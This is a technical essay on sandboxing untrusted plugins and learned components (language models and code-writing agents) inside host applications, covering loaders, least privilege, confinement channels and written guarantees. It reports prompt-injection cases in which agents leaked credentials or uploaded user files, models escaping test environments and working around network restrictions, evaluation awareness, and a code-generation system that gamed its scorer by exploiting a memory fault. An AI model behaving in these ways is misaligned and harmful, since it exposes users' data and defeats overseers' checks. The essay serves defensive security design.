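# Sandboxing untrusted learned components inside software agent hosts

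## Hosts, plugins and learned components

A plugin is software that adds a function to an existing program, the host, without anyone having to rebuild the host. In the mid-1970s, a text editor on Univac mainframes let users start a second program from inside it, and that program could inspect and change the text the editor held in memory. Browsers, mail clients and audio editors later adopted the same design, which let their developers ship a smaller program while outsiders added what they needed.

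The drawback of plugins is that the host runs code its own developers did not write. *The Kernel Abstraction*, a chapter of an operating-systems textbook, gives the example of a web browser running scripts that arrive with web pages. Without protection, a malicious script could take over the browser and send the user's passwords to an attacker. A sandbox limits what such code can reach, whatever the code tries to do.

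A component is any replaceable part that a host calls through a fixed interface, and a plugin is one kind of component. A learned component is one whose behaviour comes wholly or partly from training, such as a language model or an agent built on one. A reviewer can read hand-written code and work out what it does, but training produces no comparable text, so the host has to rely more on the sandbox.

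### Processes, address spaces and the kernel

A process is a running instance of a program, which is a file of instructions on disk. Each process runs with restricted rights, and one program can have several processes running at once. The operating system records which user started each process and what privileges it has. Those privileges ordinarily apply to the whole process, so code that a host loads into its own process gets all of the host's privileges by default.

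*The Abstraction*, a chapter of the textbook *Operating Systems* by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2018), defines the address space as the running program's view of memory. It contains the program's instructions, a stack that tracks function calls in progress, and a heap for data the program creates as it runs. In the chapter's example, a process reads from virtual address 0, and the operating system and hardware together fetch the data from physical address 320 KB, where that process's memory is stored. Another process can read from its own address 0 and get different data. A process therefore cannot refer to memory outside its address space unless the operating system sets up a shared region, and it can fail without damaging other processes. A plugin loaded into the host's address space is not separated from the host in this way, so it can read or overwrite the host's data, through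 malice or an ordinary bug.

The kernel is the lowest layer of the operating system and has full control of the hardware, while everything else runs under restrictions. *The Kernel Abstraction* explains these restrictions with a thought experiment in which the kernel simulates every program one instruction at a time and checks that each instruction is permitted before carrying it out. This would be safe but slow, so processors make the same checks in hardware. A single bit records whether the processor is in kernel mode, with the checks off, or in user mode, with the checks on. In user mode, the processor blocks potentially unsafe instructions and any access to memory outside the process's own region. A timer also interrupts the process at intervals, so the kernel regains control even if the program is stuck in an endless loop.

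A process in user mode can compute, but it needs the kernel to open a file or send data over the network. It requests these operations through system calls, which transfer control to the kernel at a fixed entry point. Kernel code then checks each request and either performs or refuses it. Programmers rarely write system calls by hand and instead use library functions that make the calls for them. Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page gives the example of chdir, a function in the standard C library that wraps the kernel's call of the same name.

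A library runs in its process's address space and has no powers of its own, so a check in a library restricts only the code that calls that library. The kernel's check is much harder to avoid, but it normally depends on the rights of the whole process, regardless of which part made the request. When a plugin inside a mail client opens a file, the kernel applies the mail client's rights.

### The parts of a plugin architecture

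Most plugin systems share a few parts. The interface defines the functions the host can call on a component, their arguments and the type of the result. Discovery is how the host finds components, typically by looking in an agreed directory or reading a configuration file. A component usually comes with a manifest, a short file that gives its name, its version, the version of the interface it fits and where its code starts. Some manifests also list the permissions the component needs.

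The host then loads the component, most simply by bringing a shared library into its own process at runtime. The component registers by giving the host references to its functions, which the host stores in a table under the component's name. To call the component, the host looks up the function in that table and makes an ordinary function call. Hosts also commonly offer services that plugins can call, such as reading the open document or adding a menu item.

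Neither the interface nor the manifest confines the component. An interface such as "takes a folder, returns text" describes what passes between host and component, but not what else the component does while it runs. A manifest that lists "read files" is a statement by the component's author, and it restricts the component only if another mechanism blocks everything the list omits.

A host can also run the component in a separate process. Browsers long used helper applications, separate programs that opened file types the browser could not display. A helper has its own address space, so the browser keeps running if the helper crashes. With this design, calls to the component become messages between the two processes, and the rest of the architecture can stay mostly the same.

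### An example host

The running example is a document assistant, a desktop program that helps its user keep track of a large store of documents. Its "summarise this folder" command makes a single plugin call, in which the host passes a folder and receives text. Any of three components can handle this call.

- Component A is a hand-written summariser. It scores each sentence by the words it contains and returns the highest-scoring sentences.
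- Component B is a language model. It takes the text of the documents as input and returns a summary.
- Component C is an agent. It writes short programs, runs them to open spreadsheets, unpack archives or total a column of figures, and draws on the results for its summary.

The assistant can read and write all of the user's files, because the user may point it at any folder. It holds a mail credential, a stored token it uses to send finished summaries from the user's account. It also has a network connection, which it needs to reach the mail server and fetch updates.

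Summarising one folder needs read access to that folder and very little else. *The Kernel Abstraction* states the principle of least privilege, that each part of a system should have only the privileges it needs to do its job. A plain in-process plugin architecture falls well short of this, because A, B and C all receive every privilege the assistant has. These privileges are more dangerous in combination, because a component that can reach only the files can damage them, but one that can also reach the network or the mail credential can send them to someone else.

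### Weights, runtime and agent loop

People use "the model" to mean a file, a program that computes with it, or a larger program that acts on the results. A sandbox has to treat these three differently.

Training produces the weights, which are large arrays of numbers stored in a file. They are data and do nothing on their own, although some model file formats can also carry code.

The runtime is the program that reads the weights and computes with them. For a typical language model, it converts the input text to numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This program is ordinary software with the usual kinds of bugs, and training the model does not change the runtime's code. A reviewer can learn how the arithmetic works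 by reading all of the source code, but not what summary the model will produce for a given folder.

An agent loop turns the runtime's output into actions. In component C, the loop sends the model the user's request and a description of the one available action, "run this program". The runtime returns text, which the loop searches for a program in the agreed format. The loop runs the program and adds its printed output to the model's next input. This continues until the model returns a finished summary or the loop reaches its limit on rounds. For a folder of forty invoices, the model might first produce a program that lists the files, then one that adds up the amounts, and then the summary. The programs access the files with whatever rights the loop passes to them, while the model's weights and arithmetic never access the files.

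Component B consists of weights and a runtime, and component C adds a loop around them. These parts can run on different machines. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the user's computer has neither the weights nor the runtime, and the assistant sends documents out and receives text back. The loop, which is the part that acts, may well still run on the user's computer.

### Three routes from the component to the host

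A learned component can affect its host when the host loads the component's file, when the host interprets the component's output, or when the loop runs code that the model wrote.

Loading happens before the user asks for a summary. If the file contains code that the loader executes, or malformed contents that trigger a flaw in the loader, the harm is done before the first call, even if the model's weights are good.

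From the first call onwards, the effect of Component B's output depends on what the host does with the string it returns. An assistant that displays the summary as plain text exposes its user to little more than a wrong or misleading summary. If the assistant renders the summary as a web page, it will fetch any images the text links to over its network connection. If it looks for a line beginning "send to" and mails the summary accordingly, the model's output helps determine how the mail credential is used. The output also depends on the documents, one of which may contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows. Whoever wrote that document may then have some influence over what the host does.

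Component C adds another route, which is running code. A program can do anything that the rights of its process permit, and usually neither the component's developer nor the user has read it, because it did not exist until the call. One could fairly call this an extreme case of interpreting output, but the range of possible effects is wider. If a loop accepts only "open this file" and "go to the next page", its developer can examine every possible action. This is not possible when the loop accepts whole programs, so the limits have to apply to the process that runs them.

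| Component | Loading the file | Interpreting the output | Running code the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hand-written summariser | Yes; the file is itself code | Yes; it copies sentences out of the documents | No |
| B, model that returns text | Yes; weights and runtime | Yes | Only if the host runs the returned text |
| C, agent that writes and runs code | Yes; weights, runtime and loop | Yes | Yes, possibly many times in one call |

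### Visiting programs in the 1990s

Hosts had to deal with unreviewed programs well before language models. In the 1990s researchers and companies built platforms for mobile agents, programs that could suspend themselves on one computer and resume on another across the network. The first commercial system was General Magic's Telescript. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) describes how Telescript verified which person or organisation an agent acted for and used a permit to limit the instructions it could execute and the resources it could use. *D'Agents* (Gray, Kotz and colleagues, 1998) lists "protect the machine" first among four security problems. It reports that nearly all systems handled this problem as Telescript had, by verifying the owner's identity, setting limits according to that identity and running the agent in an environment that enforced them. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen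 and Karygiannis, 1999), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats attacks by an agent on its platform as a separate category, which includes posing as another agent, exhausting the platform's resources and accessing data without authorisation. It notes that such a platform has to accept code from outside the organisation that nobody there has reviewed. The field shrank soon afterwards. Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna (2007), in *Is Code Still Moving Around?*, cite a list of 72 mobile-agent systems in 2000 but could point to no widespread application seven years later. *Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 2004) gives ten reasons for the failure, among them that agents are difficult to authenticate and control and that they resemble worms, malicious programs that copy themselves between machines.

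Component C puts the document assistant in much the same position as those platforms, except that the model generates the unreviewed code at run time. The limits and the enforcing environment carry over directly, but the identity check is harder to apply, and it was already a problem in the 1990s. Vigna pointed out that a mobile agent had several identities (its developer, whoever signed its code, whoever dispatched it and the last machine it visited) and that it was unclear which should determine its rights. A program from component C usually has no signer, and it could be attributed to the company that trained the model, the developer of the loop, the user who asked for a summary or the author of any document in the folder. If it runs with the full rights of the user, the obvious choice of owner, it can reach every file the user has.

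## Writing down what the sandbox must guarantee

The document assistant's developers want component C to have far fewer rights than the user. Before they choose a mechanism, they need to write down what it must guarantee, precisely enough that someone else could prove them wrong. "No plugin can change a file outside its scratch directory" is precise enough, because one such change would refute it. "Plugins run in a secure sandbox" is too vague for any observation to contradict.

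### The parts of a guarantee

Security engineers usually distinguish three properties. Integrity means the component cannot change anything it lacks permission to change, such as the user's tax records. Confidentiality means information reaches only people who should have it. Availability means the host stays usable, so a component that fills the disk violates it even if it reads nothing private. A mechanism can provide one property without the others. Read-only access to a folder protects the integrity of its documents, but a component with a network connection could still leak their contents.

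A guarantee also has to name the component behaviour it covers and the assumptions it depends on. One way to write it is:

> For every program P in the set S and every input x, if the assumptions T hold and the host grants only the access G, then running P on x does not violate property Q.

S could be all programs, or only version 2.3 of a summariser that the developers have reviewed. T normally includes the correct working of the trusted computing base, which is all the components the guarantee depends on, such as the kernel, the processor and the sandbox software. G is the policy actually in force, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

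Incidents in AI testing during 2026 involved failures of both T and G. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, recounts OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In that case the trusted computing base failed. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which one of its Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* adds a fourth and attributes the internet access to misconfigured test environments. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but the network configuration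 allowed it. Anyone checking a guarantee therefore has to check the configuration as well as the software.

### Which behaviour to cover

Harm from an agent can start in several ways. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account of the company's own agents, sorts the risks into three sources:

- User misuse, where the user directs the agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. The assistant's user might tell component C to "clear out" a folder without realising what it contains.
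- Model misbehaviour, where the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. Component C might delete old files to make room for its own.
- External attack, through the files, tools or network connections the agent uses. A supplier might send an invoice that contains a prompt injection, or a file that triggers a flaw in the runtime.

The guarantee should cover misbehaviour by the model as well as attacks, because there is now a fair amount of evidence that models misbehave. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact. Such behaviour also appears to be rare. In the system card for Claude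 Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, Anthropic found attempts to bypass a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

Some failures are difficult to attribute to any source. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, describe unintentional prompt injection, in which a badly worded request or drift in a long conversation overrides the system's instructions without an attacker. A guarantee limited to "malicious plugins" would not cover this. Covering everything the component could do is simpler and safer.

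### Every program, or a vetted one

Butler Lampson took this approach in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which set out to confine "an arbitrary program". He treated confinement as a constraint that a system can impose on a running program, not as a property of the program itself. If the kernel refuses a process access to a file, the refusal applies equally to component A's code, to a compromised runtime in component B and to a program that component C's model wrote ten seconds earlier. A claim of the form "for every program inside the boundary" therefore does not depend on whether the program was learned.

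Many other assurances cover only a particular component, or components that resemble it. A developer may trust a component because a colleague read the code, because its supplier has a good reputation or because it behaved well in nearly all tests. Such evidence can be quite strong for component A. A reviewer can see that nothing in the program opens a network connection, so no document will make it open one, barring a memory error.

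Review is much less useful for components B and C because their behaviour depends on the input in a far more open-ended way. Component A's documents select among behaviours spelled out in its source code, while component C's documents help determine which programs exist. A reviewer would have to consider folders that nobody has assembled yet. Inspecting the weights does not help, because they contain no explicit rule such as "if the folder contains an invoice, send it".

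Developers mostly test models instead, but a test supports a claim about ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 very consistently labelled records of real internal use as more realistic than test records, except for a narrow group of tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes. Tests are still useful, but a good average in tests is weaker evidence of a good average in use.

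Test results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. On one prompt injection benchmark, attackers with a hundred attempts succeeded 6.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.6% against its successor, Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking enabled. An assistant switched from one model to the other would need a new assessment, but a guarantee that covers all programs would still hold if the host granted the same access.

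### Rice's theorem

Automatic vetting has a limit even for ordinary code. Rice's theorem (1953) applies to properties that depend on what a program computes, not how its source code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

For the same reason, no checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever sends a file over the network. Given any self-contained calculation K, someone could write a program that runs K and sends a file once K finishes. The checker's answer for that program would reveal whether K ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every K.

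Useful checkers exist, but they make some errors or restrict the programs they handle. A cautious checker rejects every program it cannot prove safe, including many that are safe. A sandbox avoids the problem by checking each request to open a connection when it arrives, so it does not need to predict whether the program will make one.

Rice's theorem applies directly to the programs that component C writes. It is less relevant to the arithmetic in component B, because a model with maximum input and output lengths finishes after a bounded number of steps, so in principle someone could try every input. But with 100,000 possible text fragments and an input of 1,000 fragments, there would be 10^5,000 inputs, which is too many to check in practice.

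### What a low attack success rate can support

Developers also train models to resist prompt injection and add classifiers that look for it. These defences are probabilistic, so they reduce how often attacks succeed but don't rule them out. In an account of its containment work, Anthropic reports results from Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts.

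If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The reported figure is clearly lower, which might suggest that an attacker's later attempts are less effective than the first.

The numbers do not establish that, because rounding alone could explain the gap. "Roughly 0.1%" could be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, and independent attempts at those rates would give between 4.9% and 13.9%. A true rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%.

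Differences between scenarios could also explain it. The benchmark has 19 scenarios, and an average success rate of 0.1% might come entirely from one of them. That scenario's rate would then be 1.9%, and an attacker would succeed there at least once in 100 independent attempts about 85% of the time. Averaged over all 19 scenarios, the result is 4.5%. If two scenarios shared the successes equally, the average would be 6.5%. Unequal success rates always pull the average below the simple formula's result, because further attempts add little where the attacker has probably succeeded already.

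Other results show that successes do cluster. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of 14 computer-use scenarios with 200 attempts on each. With extended thinking and no additional safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If the attempts had been independent and the scenarios equally difficult, about nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one success. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 99% for 100 attempts, and the gap is too large for rounding to explain. Clustering helps a defender little, because an attacker who finds the weak scenario can return to it, and in the Opus 5 test about 7.6% of the attempts on that scenario succeeded.

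The gap is also little evidence of how a more skilled attacker would do. Anthropic's containment account calls the 100 attempts adaptive, but the Opus 4.8 system card describes a pool of attacks that people had devised against earlier models and that Gray Swan selected because they worked on several of them. A separate test used an attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 4.7 with thinking enabled, it succeeded at least once within 200 attempts in 60% of the scenarios, or 25% with additional safeguards. The settings differ too much to compare these results directly with the 5–6%, but they are a reason not to treat that figure as an upper limit.

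These tests also cover only instructions hidden in outside data. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on the user's intent, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) would have prevented the loss.

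Models have since become more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because recent models had nearly reached its limit. On its replacement, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time when allowed up to 15 attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test it includes. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, welcomes the progress but maintains that prompt injection cannot be prevented in the general case.

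Even a 0.1% attack success rate matters at scale. If an attacker sent a document to 10,000 users of the assistant and each faced that risk, the expected number of successes would be ten, whether or not the attempts were independent. Lower rates are useful, particularly where a sandbox cannot help, but they cannot support a guarantee that covers every program or every document.

### Faults and granted access

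A guarantee that covers all programs still depends on code review, because a fault in the trusted computing base can invalidate the guarantee. But reviewers can concentrate on a fixed body of ordinary software that many hosts share. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products was dependable, while a network filter it built itself failed. The assistant's developers should therefore expect their own policy code to need more scrutiny than the kernel does.

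That filter's failure also shows how an agent can do harm through access it was granted. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, needs to contact Anthropic's service, so the filter allowed connections to it. Hidden instructions in a file caused the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account on the same service. In Anthropic's assessment, the sandbox had worked perfectly. A guarantee that the agent connects only to approved destinations would have held even as the user's files reached someone else. Developers should write down the outcome they want before turning it into a list of permitted connections.

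*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to June 2026, applies a similar form of guarantee to the whole agent. It distinguishes five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution, one agent and another, and the system and its environment. Each boundary has a contract that limits how much trust and authority anything crossing it has, what operations it may lead to and what state it may affect. A crossing is a violation only if it exceeds those limits. The survey classifies an incident by the earliest contract it violates and treats later violations as propagation.

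Suppose hidden instructions in an invoice cause component C to write a program that reads the mail credential. Under this scheme, the failure begins at the environment boundary, where the document's text gains the authority of an instruction, and spreads to the execution boundary, where the program reads the credential. A sandbox can prevent the second violation for every program. The first is much harder to state as a checkable guarantee, because no mechanism measures how much authority a sentence has inside a model. The survey acknowledges that the field lacks stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege. Its contracts help locate a failure, but only some of their terms are enforceable for now.

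### Lampson's confinement problem

Confidentiality is harder to guarantee than integrity because information can leave without any forbidden access. In Lampson's version of the problem, a customer gives private data to a service that somebody else owns. If the service failed to perform as advertised, the customer would have the wrong result as evidence, but there would generally be no sign if it leaked the data to its owner. The confinement problem is to prevent that leak whatever program the service runs. Here, the document assistant is the customer and its component is the service.

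Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a program can leak information. Later writers usually call storage channels covert too, but his division is useful for a host.

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Example in the document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Storage, which the service writes and another program reads | A temporary file that the owner can open | A cache that another plugin can read |
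| Legitimate, which has a proper use | The bill, of which the owner gets a copy | The usage record that a model vendor keeps for billing |
| Covert, which nobody intended for communication | The service's effect on the speed of the system | The time a summary takes |

Lampson's first requirement was that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Otherwise the program could collect one customer's data and pass it to its owner when the owner called. An agent that saves notes from one folder and consults them while summarising another violates this requirement, even if its author added the notes to improve the summaries.

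Total isolation, in which a program calls no other program, would be enough to confine a program without memory. Lampson considered this impractical, since even requests to the operating system count as calls. His alternative lets a confined program call trusted programs, and requires the system to confine any untrusted program that the confined program calls. For component C, every program the model writes, and anything those programs start, must inherit the confinement.

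Lampson proposed closing legitimate and covert channels by having the caller determine what goes into them and the operating system enforce the caller's choice. For example, the assistant could deliver every summary after exactly 30 seconds, so that the delivery time carried no information, but this would make the plugin slower for everybody. Limiting a channel's capacity would slow the plugin less. If the host rounds the delivery time to one of 16 values, each call can reveal at most four bits to an observer of that time. A 40-character mail token at eight bits per character could still leak in 80 calls, so this limit would not be enough to protect a token the component could read.

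In a 1975 reply summarised in Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner argued that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert channels would slow them unreasonably. Better code does not remove the difficulty, because a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software that is working properly, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*. Processors add side channels, including speculative-execution leaks, which matter most when a component shares a process with the host. A realistic guarantee therefore lists which channels the sandbox closes and which remain open.

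### Guarantees for components A, B and C

The guarantees below assume that the processor, kernel, sandbox software and relevant host code work correctly, and that the policy in force matches the written one. They also assume the model runs on the user's computer. They don't cover what another program on that computer could infer from timing, load or other side channels. The numerical limits are examples.

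- **Component A.** For every program loaded as component A and every folder the user selects, the program can read only that folder and its own installation files. It cannot read the mail credential, use the network or change any file outside a scratch directory, which the host erases after the call. The host stops it after 30 seconds or if it exceeds 1 GB of memory or 1 GB of disk space. The host rejects any result that exceeds 20,000 characters or contains a sentence absent from the folder.
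- **Component B.** For every weights file, every runtime and every folder, the same limits on files, credentials, network, disk space and output length apply. The host allows two minutes and 16 GB of memory. The summary may contain new sentences, false statements or instructions from a document's author, so the host displays it only as plain text and takes no action based on its contents.
- **Component C.** For every agent loop, every model and every sequence of programs the model writes, component B's limits apply to all of them together, except that the host allows ten minutes in total. Programs may change copies of the documents in the scratch directory, but not the originals. When the call ends, the host stops every process the component started and erases the directory. The host treats the summary as it treats component B's.

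If a vendor runs the model for component B or C on its own servers, the promise of no network access has to change. The host or a trusted helper sends the vendor the text that the model needs, which for component C includes whatever its programs print. The sandbox can then guarantee, at most, that the folder's contents reach only the user and the vendor. It does not extend to the vendor's machines, so what the vendor does with the contents depends on its contract, security and reputation.

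## Loading a component into the host's own process

The simplest way for the document assistant to use any of its three components is to load the component's code into its own process and call it there. Many plugin systems work this way because calls add almost no overhead and the two sides can share data by passing a memory address. But the component then shares the assistant's address space and runs with the assistant's rights, so nothing enforces the limits on file, credential and network access that the guarantees require.

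### The steps of dynamic loading

Dynamic loading brings code into a running program, which can then call it by name. Suppose component A is a shared library, a file of compiled code that programs can load at run time. On Linux, the assistant loads it with the function dlopen, finds functions in it with dlsym and releases it with dlclose. Windows has close equivalents. The sequence has seven steps.

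1. Find the file. If the host gives a full path, the loader opens that file. If it gives only a name, the loader tries a list of directories in order and takes the first match, so anyone who can write to a directory early in the list can choose which code the host loads.
2. Map it into memory. The loader asks the kernel to place the library's code and data at free addresses in the host's address space.
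3. Resolve symbols. A symbol is the name of a function or variable. The library refers to functions it does not contain, such as the one that opens a file, and the loader fills in their addresses. If the host and the library both export a function called "parse", the library's own calls to "parse" may reach the host's version.
4. Run initialisers. A library can mark functions that must run when it loads, for example to set up its global variables. The loader runs them all before dlopen returns.
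5. Look up the entry point. The host asks for "summarise" and receives an address. For a library written in C, the loader checks only that the name exists, so a function that expects different arguments passes the check and misbehaves when the host calls it.
6. Call it. The host makes an ordinary function call and waits for the function to return.
7. Unload it. The host calls dlclose, which lowers a count of how many times the host has opened the library. At zero, the loader normally runs the library's clean-up functions and removes its code from memory.

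Initialisers run before dlopen returns, so by then component A's code has already run with all of the assistant's rights. A host that loads a library to read its interface version has therefore already executed the code it meant to check. The host has to get anything it needs to know before loading from a manifest or from the bytes of the file, for example by computing a cryptographic hash of the file and comparing it with a known value.

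The host has no good way to stop the component during a call. If component A enters an endless loop, the call never returns, and killing the assistant's thread can leave shared data locked or half-written. The kernel can cap memory and processor time, but the caps normally apply to the whole process, including the assistant. The limits of 30 seconds and 1 GB in component A's guarantee are therefore unenforceable here.

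Unloading a component removes its code at best, and it does not undo what the code did. If the component overwrote a setting in the host's memory or copied the mail credential to a file, the change and the copy remain. A thread the component started may still be running, and it will crash the process if its code is removed. The host may also still hold the address of a removed function, perhaps as the handler for a menu item. Some systems do not remove the code at all. In musl, a C library common on small Linux systems, dlclose leaves every library in memory until the process ends.

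### Class loaders, bundles and modules

Other languages have their own loading mechanisms, and several keep components apart much better than a plain shared library does. They separate names, versions and lifetimes. Developers need this separation to combine plugins from many sources.

| Mechanism | What it separates | What stays shared | When component code first runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared library | Some names | All memory, all rights | During loading |
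| Java class loader | Names and versions of classes | The heap, all rights | At first use of a class |
| OSGi bundle | Names, versions and lifetimes | The heap, all rights | When the framework starts the bundle, or at first use of a class |
| Python import | Names inside each module | All objects, one version of each module, all rights | During import |
| JavaScript module in Node | Names, and usually versions | Built-in objects, all rights | During import |

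A Java class loader finds classes and defines them for the running program. Java identifies a class by its name and the loader that defined it, so two plugins with separate loaders can each use their own version of a class called PdfParser. Java also doesn't run a class's initialisers until the program first uses the class, so a host can load a class and examine its methods before any of its code runs.

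Ordinary Java code cannot construct a memory address, so a plugin written purely in Java cannot overwrite the assistant's data the way a C library can. It still shares the host's heap and can use all of it, and it can call compiled libraries, which have no such restriction on memory access. Any class can also open a file or a network connection, or end the whole process with one call. Class loaders alone never restricted these actions, though Java once had a separate mechanism for doing so, the Security Manager.

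OSGi, a specification for modular Java programs that the Eclipse development environment uses, lets a host install, start, stop and update components while the program runs. Each component is a bundle, an archive with a manifest that lists the packages it offers and the packages it needs, with version ranges. The framework gives each bundle its own class loader and hides every package that the bundle does not offer. When a bundle stops, the framework withdraws the services the bundle registered. But threads that the bundle started keep running unless its stop method ends them, and Java can reclaim the bundle's classes only once nothing refers to them, so one forgotten reference in the host keeps the old version in memory.

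Python keeps components less separate. Importing a module runs its file from top to bottom, because even a function definition is a statement that has to execute. A host that imports a plugin to see what functions it offers has therefore already run the plugin's code. Python also keeps a single table of modules for the whole process, so two plugins that need different versions of the same library conflict. Any module can replace functions in any other. For example, a summariser could replace the host's function for sending mail with its own, and the host would call the replacement without detecting the change. Removing the plugin from the table would not restore the original function.

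In Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, each module has its own names, and the usual package layout lets two plugins carry different versions of a dependency. All modules share the language's built-in objects, so a plugin that changes how lists behave changes it for the host too. Node doesn't sandbox a module's JavaScript when loading it, so a host would have to add a sandbox separately. OpenClaw's *Plugin internals* explains that once Node has evaluated a module in its current format, it keeps that module until the process exits. A compiled library also stays mapped into memory until then, and may do so even if it failed to initialise.

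### OpenClaw's in-process plugins

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read files, run commands and send messages for its user. Its main process, the Gateway, loads plugins much as the document assistant would. It first reads their manifests, so it can validate settings without running plugin code, and then loads the enabled plugins' modules through Node. Each plugin registers services such as web search or speech. The Gateway can reject a plugin that tries to register a name already in use, and if registration fails, it removes whatever the plugin had added.

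Before replacing a plugin, the Gateway normally gives current work up to 60 seconds to finish. If a retiring plugin's calls or clean-up exceed a five-second limit, the Gateway cuts off the plugin's ordinary access and rejects its late results. The plugin's code keeps running until it finishes on its own, because the Gateway cannot safely kill code in its own process.

OpenClaw does not sandbox plugins written for its own interface (native plugins). Its documentation describes them as running inside the Gateway with the same trust as the core code. A bug in a native plugin can crash the Gateway, and a malicious plugin can run arbitrary code.

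OSV's *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026), a security advisory from March 2026, concerns a helper function that lets plugins run operating system commands. OpenClaw responded that plugins already have the same operating system privileges as the OpenClaw process, so the helper crosses no additional boundary. The advisory tells users to install only trusted plugins and notes that OpenClaw's security policy now describes such helpers as conveniences.

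The reasoning is sound, because a plugin in the Gateway's process can start other programs through Node without the helper. OpenClaw treats a plugin much as an operating system treats a program the user installed, and its security guidance assumes one trusted operator for each Gateway. Plugins are designed to execute code, so *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* gives "plugins execute code" as an example of a false positive. It counts 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid.

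This position leaves many precautions to the user. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises users to install plugins only from sources they trust, list the permitted plugins explicitly, pin exact versions and inspect the unpacked code before enabling it. But the list identifies plugins by name and does not verify where their code came from. Installing or updating a plugin can itself run code, and OpenClaw has no built-in check that blocks dangerous code at that point, although an operator can supply one. Inspection requires reading the code, which most users of a personal assistant probably cannot do.

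OpenClaw warns before installing a plugin from an arbitrary new source, and its plugin marketplace, ClawHub, scans packages and can block downloads of malicious ones. *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* also describes a shared library of file functions that block writes outside a plugin's folder. These functions protect against mistakes by well-meaning authors, but OpenClaw points out that a plugin with permission to run shell commands can bypass them.

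If the document assistant adopted the same position, its guarantee would no longer cover every program loaded as component A. It would cover only a specific version that someone trustworthy had checked.

### Why browsers gave up NPAPI

Web browsers relied on trusted in-process plugins for years before abandoning them. Netscape introduced the Netscape Plugin API (NPAPI) in the mid-1990s, and other browsers adopted it. Plugins such as Flash ran as compiled code inside the browser's own process, so a crash in a video player could close every open page.

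The security problem was worse, and it did not depend on malicious plugins. Users had good reason to trust the companies that made the popular plugins, but those companies did not control the data their plugins processed. Any website could send data to an installed plugin, and a memory error in the plugin could give the website's owner the user's rights.

Browser makers first moved plugins into separate processes, Chrome at its launch in 2008 and Firefox in 2010. This contained crashes, but many plugins kept the user's full rights because they were written to depend on them. In 2013 Google announced that Chrome would phase out NPAPI, which it blamed for hangs, crashes and security incidents. It completed the removal in 2015. Firefox ended support for every NPAPI plugin except Flash in 2017. By then browsers could play video and draw graphics themselves, so most users had little need for the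 old plugins.

The document assistant is exposed in the same way as those browsers. Its user may trust component A's author completely, but the documents in the folder can come from anyone.

### Model-written code in the same process as its scorer

With Component C, the assistant's process would load code that a model has just written. Some evidence of what can happen then comes from systems in which a model writes a program and a second program, the scorer, runs it and grades the result.

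Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, released in February 2025, used language models to write GPU kernels, small programs for graphics processors that are unrelated to the operating system's kernel. A scorer checked each program's results for correctness and measured its speed, and the system kept improving the fastest ones. Sakana AI claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that an outside user examined some of the programs and found that they had cheated the evaluation. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), third-party analysis failed to verify the claimed speeds. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code and avoided the correctness check "in a number of cases".

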